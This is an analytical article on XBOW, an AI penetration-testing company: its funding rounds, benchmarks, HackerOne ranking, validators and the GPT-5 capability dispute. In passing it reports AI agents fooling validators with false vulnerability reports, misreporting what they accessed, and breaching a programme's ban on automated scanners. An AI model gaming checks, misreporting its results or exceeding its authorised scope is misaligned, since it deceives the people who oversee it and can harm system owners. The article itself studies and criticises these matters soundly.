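# XBOW's venture funding for autonomous AI penetration testing, 2024–2025

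## The founding of XBOW and its $20 million seed round, 2024

XBOW is an American company that sells an AI system for attacking software. Customers authorise it to attack their own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Oege de Moor, a computer scientist who had led the creation of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, founded the company in January 2024. Investors put in $20 million that year and another $75 million in June 2025. Both times, XBOW published test results to show that its software could do a skilled hacker's work, and those results became part of a wider debate about how well AI can hack.

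### Penetration tests, bug bounties and AI agents

Security specialists call an authorised attack of this kind a penetration test. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, compares it to a health check that catches high blood pressure before it does harm. The customer and the testers first agree on what the testers may attack and when. The testers then look for flaws with the tools and techniques a real attacker would use. Where they can, they prove a flaw is real by building an exploit, a working attack that uses it. Under the UK government's guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, they then report how severe each weakness is and how easily someone could exploit it.

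Penetration testers need years of training, and a single test often takes weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Automated vulnerability detection startup Xbow nabs $120M* (2026). In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor* (December 2024), de Moor said that a test typically costs about $18,000 and that organisations therefore test only once or twice a year. Their software changes much faster than that, so a clean report gives little assurance about code written months later.

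Organisations can also buy the same skill through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. The outsiders choose their own hours and targets. HackerOne, whose US ranking XBOW topped in 2025, runs one of the largest such programmes.

XBOW's idea was to have an AI agent do the tester's work. A language model by itself only produces text, while an agent is a language model that runs tools and commands in a loop to reach a goal. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) describes this loop in coding assistants, where the agent inspects a file or a website, writes some code, runs it, observes the output and revises. Much of web hacking fits this pattern, since a tester also sends a request, reads the response and adjusts the next attempt. Engineers use the term "harness" for the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, limits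 and checks.

### De Moor and his team

De Moor was an academic for more than twenty years. He completed his doctorate at Oxford in 1992 and became a tutor at Magdalen College the next year, according to the college's profile, *Professor Oege de Moor*. His research moved from the mathematics of algorithms to tools for programmers, and this later work led to Semmle, a company founded in 2006. Semmle's software treated source code as a database, so an engineer could write a short query to search a whole codebase for a known dangerous pattern. The University of Oxford's *REF2021 IMPACT CASE STUDY* lists Google, Microsoft and NASA among Semmle's clients. De Moor gave up teaching in 2015 to run Semmle, and in 2019 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary, bought it for an undisclosed sum. Global University Venturing reported that the sale gave an exit to backers, including the venture firm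 Accel, that had invested $31 million.

At GitHub, de Moor turned to AI. In August 2020, he and several colleagues circulated an internal paper titled "An Automated AI Programmer: Fact or Fiction?" Mario Rodriguez, then GitHub's vice-president of product, traced Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, back to that paper. In his talk *The AI Evolution*, Rodriguez (2023) put Copilot's annualised revenue above $100 million.

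Both jobs influenced XBOW. Semmle's product pointed to possible flaws, but the company's researchers still had to write the exploits by hand, which de Moor told Sequoia Capital he had found "kind of embarrassing". On the Copilot project, he gave an early model the exercises he used to set in Oxford interviews. It failed when given one attempt but solved most of them when given a hundred or a thousand. He concluded that better models would need fewer tries. The result is encouraging for automated hacking, where a program can often check whether an attempt has worked.

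GeekWire reported that he built XBOW with some of the original Copilot engineers, including Albert Ziegler, a co-author of the 2020 paper. Nico Waisman, a former Semmle researcher who had since led information security at the ride-hailing company Lyft, took charge of security. The team also included Diego Jurado and Joel Noguera, who were known for finding flaws through HackerOne, and Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who had taught offensive security at New York University. The company had thirteen people when it published its first results.

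### The seed round

A start-up usually raises money in rounds, selling shares to investors each time. The seed round comes first, when there is a founding team and perhaps a prototype, and Series A, B and C follow as the company grows. XBOW raised $20 million in its seed round. AngelList, a platform for start-up investing, says that most seed rounds are under $2 million but that larger ones have become more common.

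De Moor's announcement, *Sequoia Capital leads $20M seed round in XBOW*, is dated 30 July 2023, about five months before the company existed, but XBOW's blog index gives the date as 30 July 2024. CyberMaterial's *AI-Powered XBOW to Automate Pen-Testing* (2024) had already reported the $20 million and named Sequoia on 16 July, the day after XBOW introduced itself to the public.

Konstantine Buhler and Lauren Reeder led the investment for Sequoia Capital. De Moor had been through Arc, Sequoia's training programme for early-stage founders. Several angel investors joined the round. De Moor named Amjad Masad and Michele Catasta of the coding company Replit; Olivier Pomel, who founded the monitoring company Datadog; the former ambassador Howard H. Leach; and Joseph M. Hall.

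De Moor said the world needed such a company because AI was letting millions of people with no security training write software, which meant more software to secure, and because attackers had begun to use AI themselves. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with XBOW* repeats both points and adds that testers were in short supply, with nearly two-thirds of organisations having named finding skilled people as their biggest challenge in keeping up a testing programme. The firm also strongly emphasised de Moor's record and his ability to attract talent.

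These arguments are mostly about demand. They make it likely that automating penetration tests would be very profitable if it could be done, but they don't show whether XBOW could do it. Sonya Huang of Sequoia also raised a commercial problem on the podcast. Penetration testing was a small market made up largely of human services, and venture investors normally look for big markets with software's profit margins. De Moor replied that the market was small because so few people could do the work. He planned to charge a subscription based on the number of engineers a customer employed, and to sell extra "attack hours" to customers who wanted a deeper search. Huang summarized the plan as drawing on companies' services budgets while keeping software's margins.

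Buhler acknowledged that when Sequoia first partnered with de Moor, nobody knew whether AI would perform even remotely as well as humans. "It was science," he said. De Moor said he had expected to need at least a year to reach reasonable proficiency, and even then to match only a mediocre tester. Both men were speaking on Sequoia's own podcast after the good results had come in, and modest early expectations make both investor and founder look good. Still, their account fits the order of events. Sequoia's early commitment was a bet on the team and on where language models were heading.

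### The first results

XBOW had test results by the time the round became public. In *Introducing XBOW*, published on 15 July 2024, de Moor (2024) reported that the system had solved 75% of 543 web security exercises without human help. The exercises came from PortSwigger, PentesterLab and other companies that train security professionals. De Moor and Sequoia both cite this figure in their funding posts.

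A language model may well have read the solutions to these exercises during training, because security students all over the world practise on them and write up the answers. De Moor told Sequoia that his first reaction to the score was that something must be wrong and that the model was "simply regurgitating the answers".

XBOW therefore commissioned new exercises. According to Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, the company gave several penetration testing firms a list of the types of flaw to cover and left the design to them. SecurityWeek's Naraine, in *Ex-GitHub Engineers Raise $20M to Enhance Pen-Testing with AI-Powered XBOW*, called the exercises in-house work, which is right only in the sense that XBOW ordered them. The XBOW benchmark consists of 104 small web applications, each running in its own isolated environment. To solve an exercise, an attacker must retrieve a hidden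 text string, called a flag, that can be reached only by exploiting the application's flaw. According to *Mako* (2026), a later paper on a rival system, the makers rated 45 of the exercises easy, 51 medium and 8 hard.

XBOW solved 85% of the 104 exercises. De Moor had already reported that score on 15 July, but it was hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same tasks. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) provided that comparison on 5 August, six days after the funding post. XBOW hired five testers from established firms, one at principal level, one at staff level, two seniors and a junior, and gave them 40 hours to solve as many of the exercises as they could. The principal tester, Federico Muttis, who had more than twenty years of experience, also scored 85%, while XBOW took 28 minutes to reach that score. The staff tester solved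 59%, and the other three solved no more than that.

Muttis and XBOW each solved 88 exercises, and the staff tester solved 61. Between them, the five people solved 91 exercises, or 87.5%, only three more than Muttis solved alone. XBOW beat all five on the easy and medium exercises, while Muttis came first on the hard ones and XBOW second. The set had only eight hard exercises, each worth 12.5 percentage points, so that ranking should not carry much weight.

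### What the comparison could show

For mid-2024, this was good evidence that XBOW, given a small web application with a flaw in it, could find and exploit the flaw about as often as an expert working under a time limit. The exercises were new, so XBOW was unlikely to have memorised the answers. It had to capture a flag to succeed, which ruled out bluffing and lenient marking. XBOW published the exercises in September 2024 so that anyone could try them, and researchers and competitors have since used them to test their own systems.

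The difference in speed is harder to interpret. Forty hours for 104 exercises gives a person only about 23 minutes for each, so the weaker human scores probably reflect the deadline as well as ability. XBOW's 28 minutes would allow 16 seconds for each if it took them one after another, so it almost certainly ran many at once. The comparison is then between one person and an unstated number of parallel runs at an unstated cost. A buyer can learn from it how long the wait would be, but very little about efficiency.

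A bigger gap, described in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), separates the exercises from a customer's systems. In an exercise, the attacker knows which machine to attack and that it has a flaw, and nobody is defending it. On a real job, the tester has to find the weak machine among many sound ones, may have to combine several flaws to succeed, and works against live defences. Dhakal and colleagues, who ran their own experiments on the XBOW benchmark, call it "not a substitute for real-world penetration testing", partly because agreeing on the scope and reporting the findings also matter.

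Knowing that a flaw exists helps an agent a great deal. On the benchmark, it never has to decide that an application is sound and move on, and it isn't penalized for guessing wrong nine times before it gets the flag. De Moor said that some flaws might take XBOW a hundred attempts, which "probably wouldn't work at a customer", because the customer would shut the test down. The early system also risked doing real damage. He compared it to an overeager teenager who finds a way into a database and offers to delete part of it. His engineers had to build guardrails to prevent such damage, along with what XBOW calls a validator, an automated check that a suspected flaw can be exploited.

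De Moor had some evidence that XBOW did not always need hints. In one exercise, its instructions were to log in to an application for managing medical prescriptions and try to read another user's prescription. His team then removed those instructions and told it only to explore. XBOW found the same flaw, apparently because the model could infer from the pages that prescriptions should be private. This is a single example, and the exercise still contained a flaw to find. But it suggests why language models might succeed where older scanners, which mostly match known patterns, had not.

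Outsiders could check little of this in 2024. The AI Agent Index's *XBOW* entry, in a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, lists the underlying model as unknown, reports no outside testing of the system's safety and describes the product as not yet launched. The missing model name bears on what Sequoia had bought. De Moor said that XBOW used models from several AI developers and that "most of the magic" lay in what his team had built on top: the tools, the guardrails and a curriculum of exercises for improving the system. He also said that every improvement in the underlying models made XBOW better. Both claims can be true, but if the underlying models mattered much more than the team's additions, competitors could get the same improvement by paying to use those models.

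By December de Moor also had examples from real systems. He told Buhler that XBOW had found a critical flaw at an early customer that morning, working through several steps until it could download a file of passwords. Buhler would say only that the customer was a very large financial institution that every listener would know. XBOW was still running such tests under human supervision with a handful of partners. Since November it had also been publishing flaws that it found in open-source software. De Moor predicted that by the following summer the company would have "significantly transformed the state of web security", and he said he hoped to demonstrate this in open source and on HackerOne.

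## How XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking, 2025

XBOW was already in use on HackerOne when de Moor told Sequoia in December 2024 that he hoped to prove the system there. In *Welcome, Hackbots* (February 2025), HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins quoted XBOW as saying that it had "played around" with bug bounties during development, had submitted 65 reports since September 2024, 20 of them critical, and had reached eleventh place in the US. By late June 2025, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports and ranked first.

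### From exercises to live systems

XBOW's engineers went to HackerOne because each easier test had left doubts about their system. The training exercises and the company's own benchmark were artificial, so in 2024 they turned to open-source software, where any flaw the system found would be new. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt (2025) explained that the team took about 25 million entries from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, and ranked them by how likely each was to be a realistic web application. XBOW then ran the best candidates on its own machines and attacked each one a hundred times for each of up to four types of flaw. By August 2025 the company had reported 174 flaws and had a backlog of about 650 more. Tracking down the maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest part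 to automate.

These were real discoveries, but XBOW had the source code in every case. Dolan-Gavitt said that agents do better with source code, which outside attackers usually don't have. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) adds that open-source web applications tend to be smaller and simpler than a large company's systems. Security researchers therefore asked how XBOW would do against live systems it knew nothing about. HackerOne offered thousands of these systems, and its results would be judged independently, since each organisation on the platform decides whether a report is worth acting on. The company also wanted to record the agent's attempts and use the records to improve its models.

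### From a programme's rules to a report

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, published on 24 June 2025, describes the process. Every programme on HackerOne has rules about which systems outsiders may attack and how. XBOW extracted these rules with language models and some manual correction. That left hundreds of thousands of possible targets, far too many for a start-up to attack, so the engineers wrote software to score them. The score depended on signs such as login forms, the number of pages an outsider could reach, the technology behind the site and the defences in front of it. Large organisations often run many near-identical copies of a site, and a flaw in one is probably in the rest. The software grouped these copies by comparing the sites' text and screenshots, so that XBOW didn't search the same application repeatedly.

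The agent then received a web address and perhaps some login details. "Off it goes and it reports a bunch of exploits," de Moor said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* Each task had a time budget. If a task took more than a hundred attempts, the engineers took it as a sign that the system needed adjusting.

A validator then checked each suspected flaw, and a person reviewed those that passed. HackerOne had admitted what it calls hackbots in February 2025 on condition that human experts investigate and confirm every finding before submission.

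### Validators

Dolan-Gavitt's case for validators starts with an example from probability. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But 1% of the 999,900 healthy people also test positive, which adds 9,999 false positives. The chance that someone who tests positive is sick is therefore 99 / (99 + 9,999), or about 1%.

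Exploitable flaws are also rare, so even a language model that judged them with 99% accuracy could overwhelm its users with false alarms. Dolan-Gavitt said that the models of the time had very high false-positive rates. Letting the model run commands to check its own work did not solve the problem. In one of his examples, an agent reported that it had read a server's password file, but because of a mistake in its command, it had read the password file on its own machine.

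XBOW required the agent to produce evidence for its findings and used ordinary code, with no AI in it, to check that evidence. When a system's owner cooperates, the simplest evidence is a planted flag like those in the XBOW benchmark. HackerOne's customers had planted no flags for XBOW, so the code had to test for effects visible from outside. For example, cross-site scripting is a common flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. To confirm this flaw, the code opens the page in an automated browser and checks whether the script runs.

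Such checks are hard to write because fooling one may be easier for a model than finding a real flaw. Dolan-Gavitt described three cases in which a model got a false cross-site scripting report past the validator, each time through a gap his team had left. Engineers must also choose how much proof to demand, since a stricter validator lets through fewer false alarms but rejects more real flaws.

The "zero false positives" in the talk's title was nearly right for planted flags, but it was a goal for live targets. In his slides, Dolan-Gavitt warned of "somewhat higher" false-positive rates for the looser checks XBOW used on several of the more serious types of flaw. De Moor told CyberScoop that the rate ran from 0 to 10% depending on the type, and XBOW wrote in its June post that some validators used a language model.

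Validators also limited what XBOW could look for. Some flaws are in an application's logic, such as letting one customer open another's records, and a program can't easily determine whether the developers intended that. XBOW did find such a flaw in Redmine, an open-source project-management system, but only after XBOW's staff had planted flags by hand. On HackerOne, it was best equipped to find flaws that produce evidence a program can recognise.

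### What the ranking counts

HackerOne ranks people by reputation, a running total of points. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a reporter earns seven points once the organisation has triaged a report, meaning it has checked the report and accepted that the flaw is real. If the organisation pays a bounty, the reporter gets another 10 to 50 points, depending on how the payment compares with that programme's average. Reporters lose points for invalid reports.

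According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, the national rankings order hackers by the reputation they have gained and include only those who have chosen to list that country in their profile. Visitors can restrict the list to a single quarter, and can view only bug bounties or only vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but usually don't pay for them. The account ranked first in the US for a quarter therefore gained more reputation in those three months than any other account listed under the US.

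A plain reputation ranking rewards volume. A single outstanding find can earn 57 points, seven for acceptance and 50 for the bounty. Nine minor flaws reported to unpaid programmes earn 63, provided none of the programmes is in HackerOne's Essential class, which gives no points. HackerOne's *90 Day Leaderboard* corrects for this by multiplying each person's reputation by their percentiles for accuracy and severity. XBOW's announcement concerned the plain reputation ranking.

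The ranking system put XBOW at a disadvantage because organisations can take months to judge a report. Established hackers therefore start each quarter with older reports that may still earn points. XBOW said it had no such reports and was surprised to come first.

### What became of the reports

XBOW published the state of its submissions as of June 2025. The table shows this data alongside the definitions in HackerOne's *Report States* and the points for each outcome.

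| Outcome | Meaning | Points | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The organisation has dealt with the flaw | +7 | 130 |
| Triaged | The flaw is real and awaits a fix | +7 | 303 |
| New | Nobody has validated the report yet | None yet | 33 |
| Pending | HackerOne's staff have made a first check and the organisation has still to decide | None yet | 125 |
| Duplicate | Someone had already reported the flaw, or the organisation knew of it | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the original report | 208 |
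| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action | 0 | 209 |
| Not applicable | The report shows no valid, reproducible flaw | −5, or 0 if the reporter withdraws it | 36 |

These figures add up to 1,044, slightly short of the "nearly 1,060" XBOW gave as its total. The rest may have been in states the company didn't list, such as reports on which an organisation had asked for more information.

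Organisations had accepted 433 reports, counting both resolved and triaged ones, or about 41% of everything XBOW submitted. It is fairer to leave out the 158 reports still waiting for a decision, which makes the share 49% of the remaining 886. Most duplicates are probably real flaws that somebody else reported sooner, so they are evidence of XBOW's hacking ability even though the customer learned nothing new from them. Counting all duplicates as real flaws raises the share from 49% to 72%.

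The "informative" reports are the largest group of failures. XBOW said many of them described real flaws that a programme's rules excluded, such as faults in another company's software. If so, the agent hacked successfully, but its operators misjudged what the customer wanted. Only the 36 "not applicable" reports, 4% of those ruled on, were plainly wrong, and XBOW said its own staff had withdrawn most of them. That figure is impressively low, but it reflects the combined work of the agent, the validators and the human reviewers.

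The same post says that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real security issue. The company's own figures contradict this, because the owners had not yet ruled on 158 reports, and another 245 had been closed as informative or not applicable.

XBOW also gave severity ratings for the reports it had submitted over the previous 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These 885 reports made up more than four-fifths of all those it had submitted, and a third of them were rated high or critical. But organisations had accepted only 433 reports in the whole campaign, so they had not accepted at least 452 of the 885, and the ratings can't be read as a count of confirmed dangerous flaws. XBOW counted 20 of its first 65 reports as critical, or 31%, against 6% in the 90-day figures. This drop fits a system that had moved from a few promising targets to a very broad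 search.

### The objections

Prins told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact, and he compared XBOW to hackers who make a living from many small flaws. The article gives XBOW's "reputation score" as around 17, but this is almost certainly its impact score, which HackerOne measures on a scale from 1 to 50. With hundreds of accepted reports, XBOW's reputation must have been in the thousands. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, looked at XBOW's profile and saw mostly "surface material". Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said that the flaws such agents find vary widely in impact but are all easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm.

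De Moor rejected this description and promised to publish more complex examples. XBOW's June post had already described a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product that employees use to connect to their company's network. The flaw affected more than 2,000 machines, but it was cross-site scripting, so it is better evidence that XBOW could find important flaws than that it could find subtle ones. Ellis's observation also roughly fits Dolan-Gavitt's account of the validators. XBOW reported what it could prove automatically, which in 2025 left out much of what the best human hackers are paid for. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* likewise credits individual researchers with most of the high-impact flaws found worldwide.

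This may matter less for a business than for a contest. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, in a discussion reproduced by frontpage, argued that there are many simple flaws that top specialists don't want to hunt and consultancies are too stretched to cover, and that a tool that found them cheaply, with few false alarms, would have a huge market. XBOW had not yet shown that it was cheap. De Moor told CyberScoop that it had so far earned less in bounties than it cost to run.

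Other critics pointed to the unpaid programmes, where there is less competition because professional hackers prefer to be paid. XBOW's figures partly support this criticism. The company said that the 303 triaged reports came mostly from vulnerability disclosure programmes, so these supplied at least a third of all its accepted reports. Commenters on Hacker News also compared XBOW's results at two companies. Walt Disney, which one commenter said pays no bounties, had found 22 of 24 closed reports valid, while AT&T, which does pay, had found 3 of 43 valid. Dolan-Gavitt replied that many reports were rejected because they were duplicates or fell under programmes' own exclusions, and another commenter noted that AT&T's exclusions were unusually broad. Two companies are too few to establish whether XBOW did worse in paid programmes, but they do show how much its acceptance rate depended on which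 programmes it chose.

The human role is the hardest to assess. XBOW called its system "fully autonomous" and said that it needed "no human input", but people helped interpret the rules and the company's security team reviewed every report. XBOW said, correctly, that HackerOne required this review. The review may have been a formality, or it may have removed many bad findings. A commenter asked how many findings the team had examined to arrive at its thousand submissions and how long that took each morning, but XBOW's post gives neither number. The evidence supports autonomy in the search itself, from a web address to a working exploit, but doesn't show how well XBOW would have done if nobody had checked its reports.

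One programme removed XBOW because its rules did not allow "automatic scanners". XBOW briefly described this as a hiccup in reading the rules. Some commenters thought it was more serious and said that a human check at the end doesn't make an automated search permissible. HackerOne's position on such bans shifted. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins advised organisations to reconsider them and judge reports by their quality. By May 2026, according to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), the platform was reminding everyone that the bans are binding and had created a stricter membership class for companies that run automation.

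### Two first places

In June, XBOW announced that it ranked first in the US. Prins confirmed the ranking, which he said was "measured by reputation". TechSpot reported that XBOW's score was nearly 25% higher than its closest human competitor's. In August, Waisman announced that XBOW had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter. He wrote that it had reached that position just before Black Hat, but did not explain why a ranking for April to June was decided in August.

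XBOW's US and global results are easy to confuse. The Hacker News headline in June said only that XBOW had "reached the top spot on HackerOne", and CyberScoop's article began similarly before specifying the US. Neither result was an all-time ranking, and another company soon matched the global one. EIN Presswire's *AI Penetration Testing Tool HACKBOX.AI Secures First Place in HackerOne's Q4 Rankings* (2026), a press release for a Singaporean firm, says that the firm's AI tool led the overall ranking for the last quarter of 2025, shortly after joining the platform.

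Several people complained to CyberScoop that a venture-funded company was competing against individuals, and Prins agreed that XBOW was "not just one person". From 5 August 2025, HackerOne listed individual researchers separately from companies and other groups.

On 18 August, Waisman wrote that XBOW would no longer try to climb the ranking. He thought the company had answered its founding question of whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one. XBOW would keep using HackerOne to try out experimental features, but would now mainly test customers' software before release. Paying customers benefit most from testing at that stage, because a flaw found before release never reaches an attacker. A cooperative customer can also provide source code and plant flags, which would let XBOW's validators confirm kinds of flaws they could not prove from outside.

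## The $75 million round and the argument over what AI can hack, 2025 to early 2026

XBOW announced a $75 million Series B, its largest funding round so far, on 24 June 2025, the same day it published its account of reaching first place in the US. Apoorv Agrawal of the investment firm Altimeter led the round, and Sequoia Capital and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, invested again. De Moor (2025) wrote in *Taking the Top Hacker in the US to New Heights* that the money would go towards selling the product and strengthening the engineering team. XBOW had until then worked with a few early partners, and it now put the product on general sale.

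De Moor put the company's total funding at $117 million. Subtracting the Series B and the $20 million seed round leaves about $22 million for the Series A, which Sequoia and Friedman had co-led. That amount is an inference, because the size of the Series A does not appear in de Moor's post, in *XBOW Announces $75M Series B Financing* from XBOW's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, or in Help Net Security's *XBOW’s AI reached the top ranks on HackerOne*. XBOW declined to disclose its valuation, according to TelecomLive's *AI tool Xbow is one of America’s best hackers*, a reposted news story. Bloomberg's *AI Security Startup Xbow Now Valued at More Than $1 Billion* (2026) gave a valuation at the next round, in March 2026.

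It isn't clear whether the ranking helped XBOW raise the money. Investors usually commit well before a company announces a round, and the company chooses the date. De Moor said the funding would "support this momentum", but didn't say that the ranking had persuaded anyone to invest. Altimeter could have watched XBOW climb, since XBOW was already eleventh in the US by February. Announcing the ranking and the funding together did attract publicity. Bloomberg covered both in *One of the Best Hackers in the Country is an AI Bot* (2025), and Help Net Security put XBOW at the top of HackerOne's "global leaderboard", a position XBOW itself had not claimed in June.

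De Moor also wrote that "leading security teams" relied on XBOW to test all their applications continuously. He didn't name any of them or disclose revenue, so outsiders had much better evidence that XBOW could find flaws than that companies would keep paying for it.

### The case for giving defenders an automated attacker

De Moor had already given his main argument on Sequoia Capital's podcast. "If we don't do it, the bad guys will get there first," he said, and he called building XBOW an imperative for the free world. Agrawal made a similar case in a television interview. According to XBOW's *Cyber Defenders and Attackers Turn to AI*, he described cybersecurity as a race between offence and defence in which even a few weeks' lead could greatly reduce a defender's exposure to new flaws.

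The argument depends on defenders being able to look for flaws first, as they can when they test an application before release. If their tool is about as good as the attackers' tools, it should find many of the flaws that attackers would have found. In an interview with Altimeter that XBOW summarized, de Moor predicted more disruption in the near term, with defenders gaining the advantage later. He did not claim that the technology would be kept from attackers.

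By late 2025 there was good evidence that attackers were using AI too. Security specialists Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron collected examples in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), published on Schneier on Security. Ukraine's computer emergency team had found Russian malware that used a language model to generate commands during an attack, and Anthropic had disrupted a criminal who used its Claude model to break into networks, steal passwords and write extortion emails. These attackers did not need XBOW, and their cases support de Moor's claim that holding it back would not have kept AI out of criminals' hands.

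The objection is that a tool that can break into a customer's system can break into anyone else's. XBOW's first answer, which de Moor gave on the podcast, was that it would offer the software only through the cloud and require customers to prove that they owned the systems they wanted tested. XBOW later said that a safety checker vets every action before the agent takes it and that network-level controls keep the agent within the agreed targets.

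These measures should make it hard to hire XBOW to attack a stranger, although the evidence for them comes from the company. They can't stop someone else from building a similar agent. XBOW relied on other companies' commercial models, and by publishing its results, it showed rivals and criminals that the approach worked.

Attackers and defenders might not benefit equally from equally good tools. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) thought that AI would tend to favour defenders slightly, because it helps them watch large networks and respond quickly. But Withers also described how this could reverse. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them. If the best AI is expensive to run, defenders may not be able to afford it for every system, while an attacker can spend the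 same money on a single target. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools and collateral damage.

Both problems apply to XBOW. De Moor told CyberScoop that it was expensive to run, and it also needed guardrails and validators that a careless criminal could do without. The benefits may go first to organisations that are already well defended, since XBOW was concentrating on sectors such as finance and healthcare. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is instead about organisations whose security lags behind that of their peers.

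Flaws also have to be fixed once they are found, and in June 2025 organisations had yet to fix 303 of the 433 they had accepted from XBOW, though some of those reports were recent. HackerOne wrote in *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* that exploits were "overloading triage teams", and Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd told CyberScoop that discovery "isn't the hard part" of bug-bounty work. De Moor planned to have agents fix flaws as well. Schneier, Adkins and Evron also expected this, but pointed out that if customers patch a supplier's software themselves, it is unclear who has checked the patch and who is liable if it breaks something. Until repairs speed up, faster searching mainly helps defenders decide which flaws to fix first.

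### What other writers took from the ranking

Others soon cited XBOW's first place in arguments that had little to do with its business. Schneier, Adkins and Evron listed it first among their examples and concluded that AI agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers in sophistication". They thought the balance between attack and defence might soon shift completely, but called their forecasts speculation.

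The ranking doesn't support the claim about sophistication, because it rewards large numbers of modest findings. They also wrote that XBOW had submitted over 1,000 new vulnerabilities, but it had submitted over 1,000 reports, many of which were duplicates or rejected. Their argument is stronger without the claim about sophistication. They observed that an agent can be useful to an attacker if it excels in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, and XBOW's campaign is good evidence of scale.

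In *Cybersecurity AI*, the roboticist Mayoral-Vilches (2025) drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same campaign. He proposed six levels of autonomy, modelled on those for self-driving cars, from no tools at all (Level 0) to a system that does everything without people (Level 5). He placed XBOW at Level 3 or 4 because people reviewed its reports before submission, and he listed its $75 million round among several that raised concerns about overpromising. A buyer who believes a tool is fully autonomous may stop supervising it when supervision matters most.

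Mayoral-Vilches was building a competing system, CAI, which he presented as working towards Level 4. His warning to buyers is still sensible, but his definition is a weaker measure of hacking ability than it seems, because it counts any point at which a person can veto the system's output as a limit on autonomy. HackerOne required human review however good the agent was, so a system could find and exploit every flaw unaided and still fall short of Level 5.

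*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites XBOW's 2024 work to support the idea that AI agents could cause failures that spread across infrastructure faster than people can respond. XBOW's results that year did not test this idea. They came from small practice applications, open-source software and a few supervised customer tests.

### The dispute over GPT-5

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 gave XBOW a chance to argue that its own software mattered as much as the model inside it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document released with the model on 7 August, reported little progress in hacking. Eight days later, XBOW announced that GPT-5 had doubled its agent's performance.

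OpenAI had tested GPT-5 in two ways. The first test used more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, which resemble XBOW's exercises but also cover subjects such as cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs. OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with standard hacking tools, ran it 16 times on each challenge and scored it on whether at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. GPT-5's main reasoning model did about as well as its predecessor, o3. The second test used five simulated networks, where an attacker has to plan and link several steps. In 30 trials on each network, the main model solved none without hints. A smaller version of GPT-5 solved one of the easier networks twice. OpenAI concluded that the models did not reach its threshold for high cyber risk.

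It also commissioned an outside test from Irregular, a security company then called Pattern Labs. Irregular ran each challenge more than once, giving GPT-5 50 turns per run. The model succeeded in 51% of attempts at avoiding detection, 49% at attacking simulated networks and 35% at finding and exploiting flaws. It solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. This was a real improvement on o3, but Irregular did not consider GPT-5 a dependable offensive tool. The model sometimes identified the right approach but failed to try it.

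XBOW compared its agent running on GPT-5 with the same agent running on its best previous setup, a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*).

| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW's internal benchmarks solved | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other setup's live findings that the agent found in one run | 23% | 70% |
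| Median number of steps to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives when testing for one type of flaw, which lets an attacker read files | 18% | 0% |

XBOW also repeated a demonstration from the Black Hat conference, in which its agent attacked live HackerOne targets for a limited time. With GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets.

That last result comes closest to the doubling in the title. The benchmark score rose by less than half, from 55% to 79%, although the failure rate fell by more than half, from 45% to 21%. The 70% and 23% figures suggest a larger gain. If each list of findings came from a single run, the flaws common to both would make up 70% of the old list and 23% of the new one, so the new list would be about three times as long. But de Moor and Ziegler didn't say how many runs produced each list, so the true ratio could be quite different.

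XBOW and OpenAI could both be right. XBOW compared GPT-5 with two rival models, while OpenAI compared it with o3, which XBOW had never found very useful. XBOW's agent attacked web applications, and OpenAI's tests also covered other kinds of hacking, where GPT-5 may have improved less. De Moor and Ziegler said they were not disputing OpenAI's assessment. But they quoted only OpenAI's own tests and left out Irregular's, which had already found an improvement.

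The harness could also account for part of the difference. OpenAI's model had tools and a simple harness, while XBOW's had tools designed for language models, specialist agents for different types of flaw and a coordinator that tracked what they had learned. XBOW's system could also make more attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A coordinator can also help with the fault Irregular noticed by assigning a new agent to an approach that another abandoned. OpenAI acknowledged that, for reasons like these, its results were probably "lower bounds on model capability".

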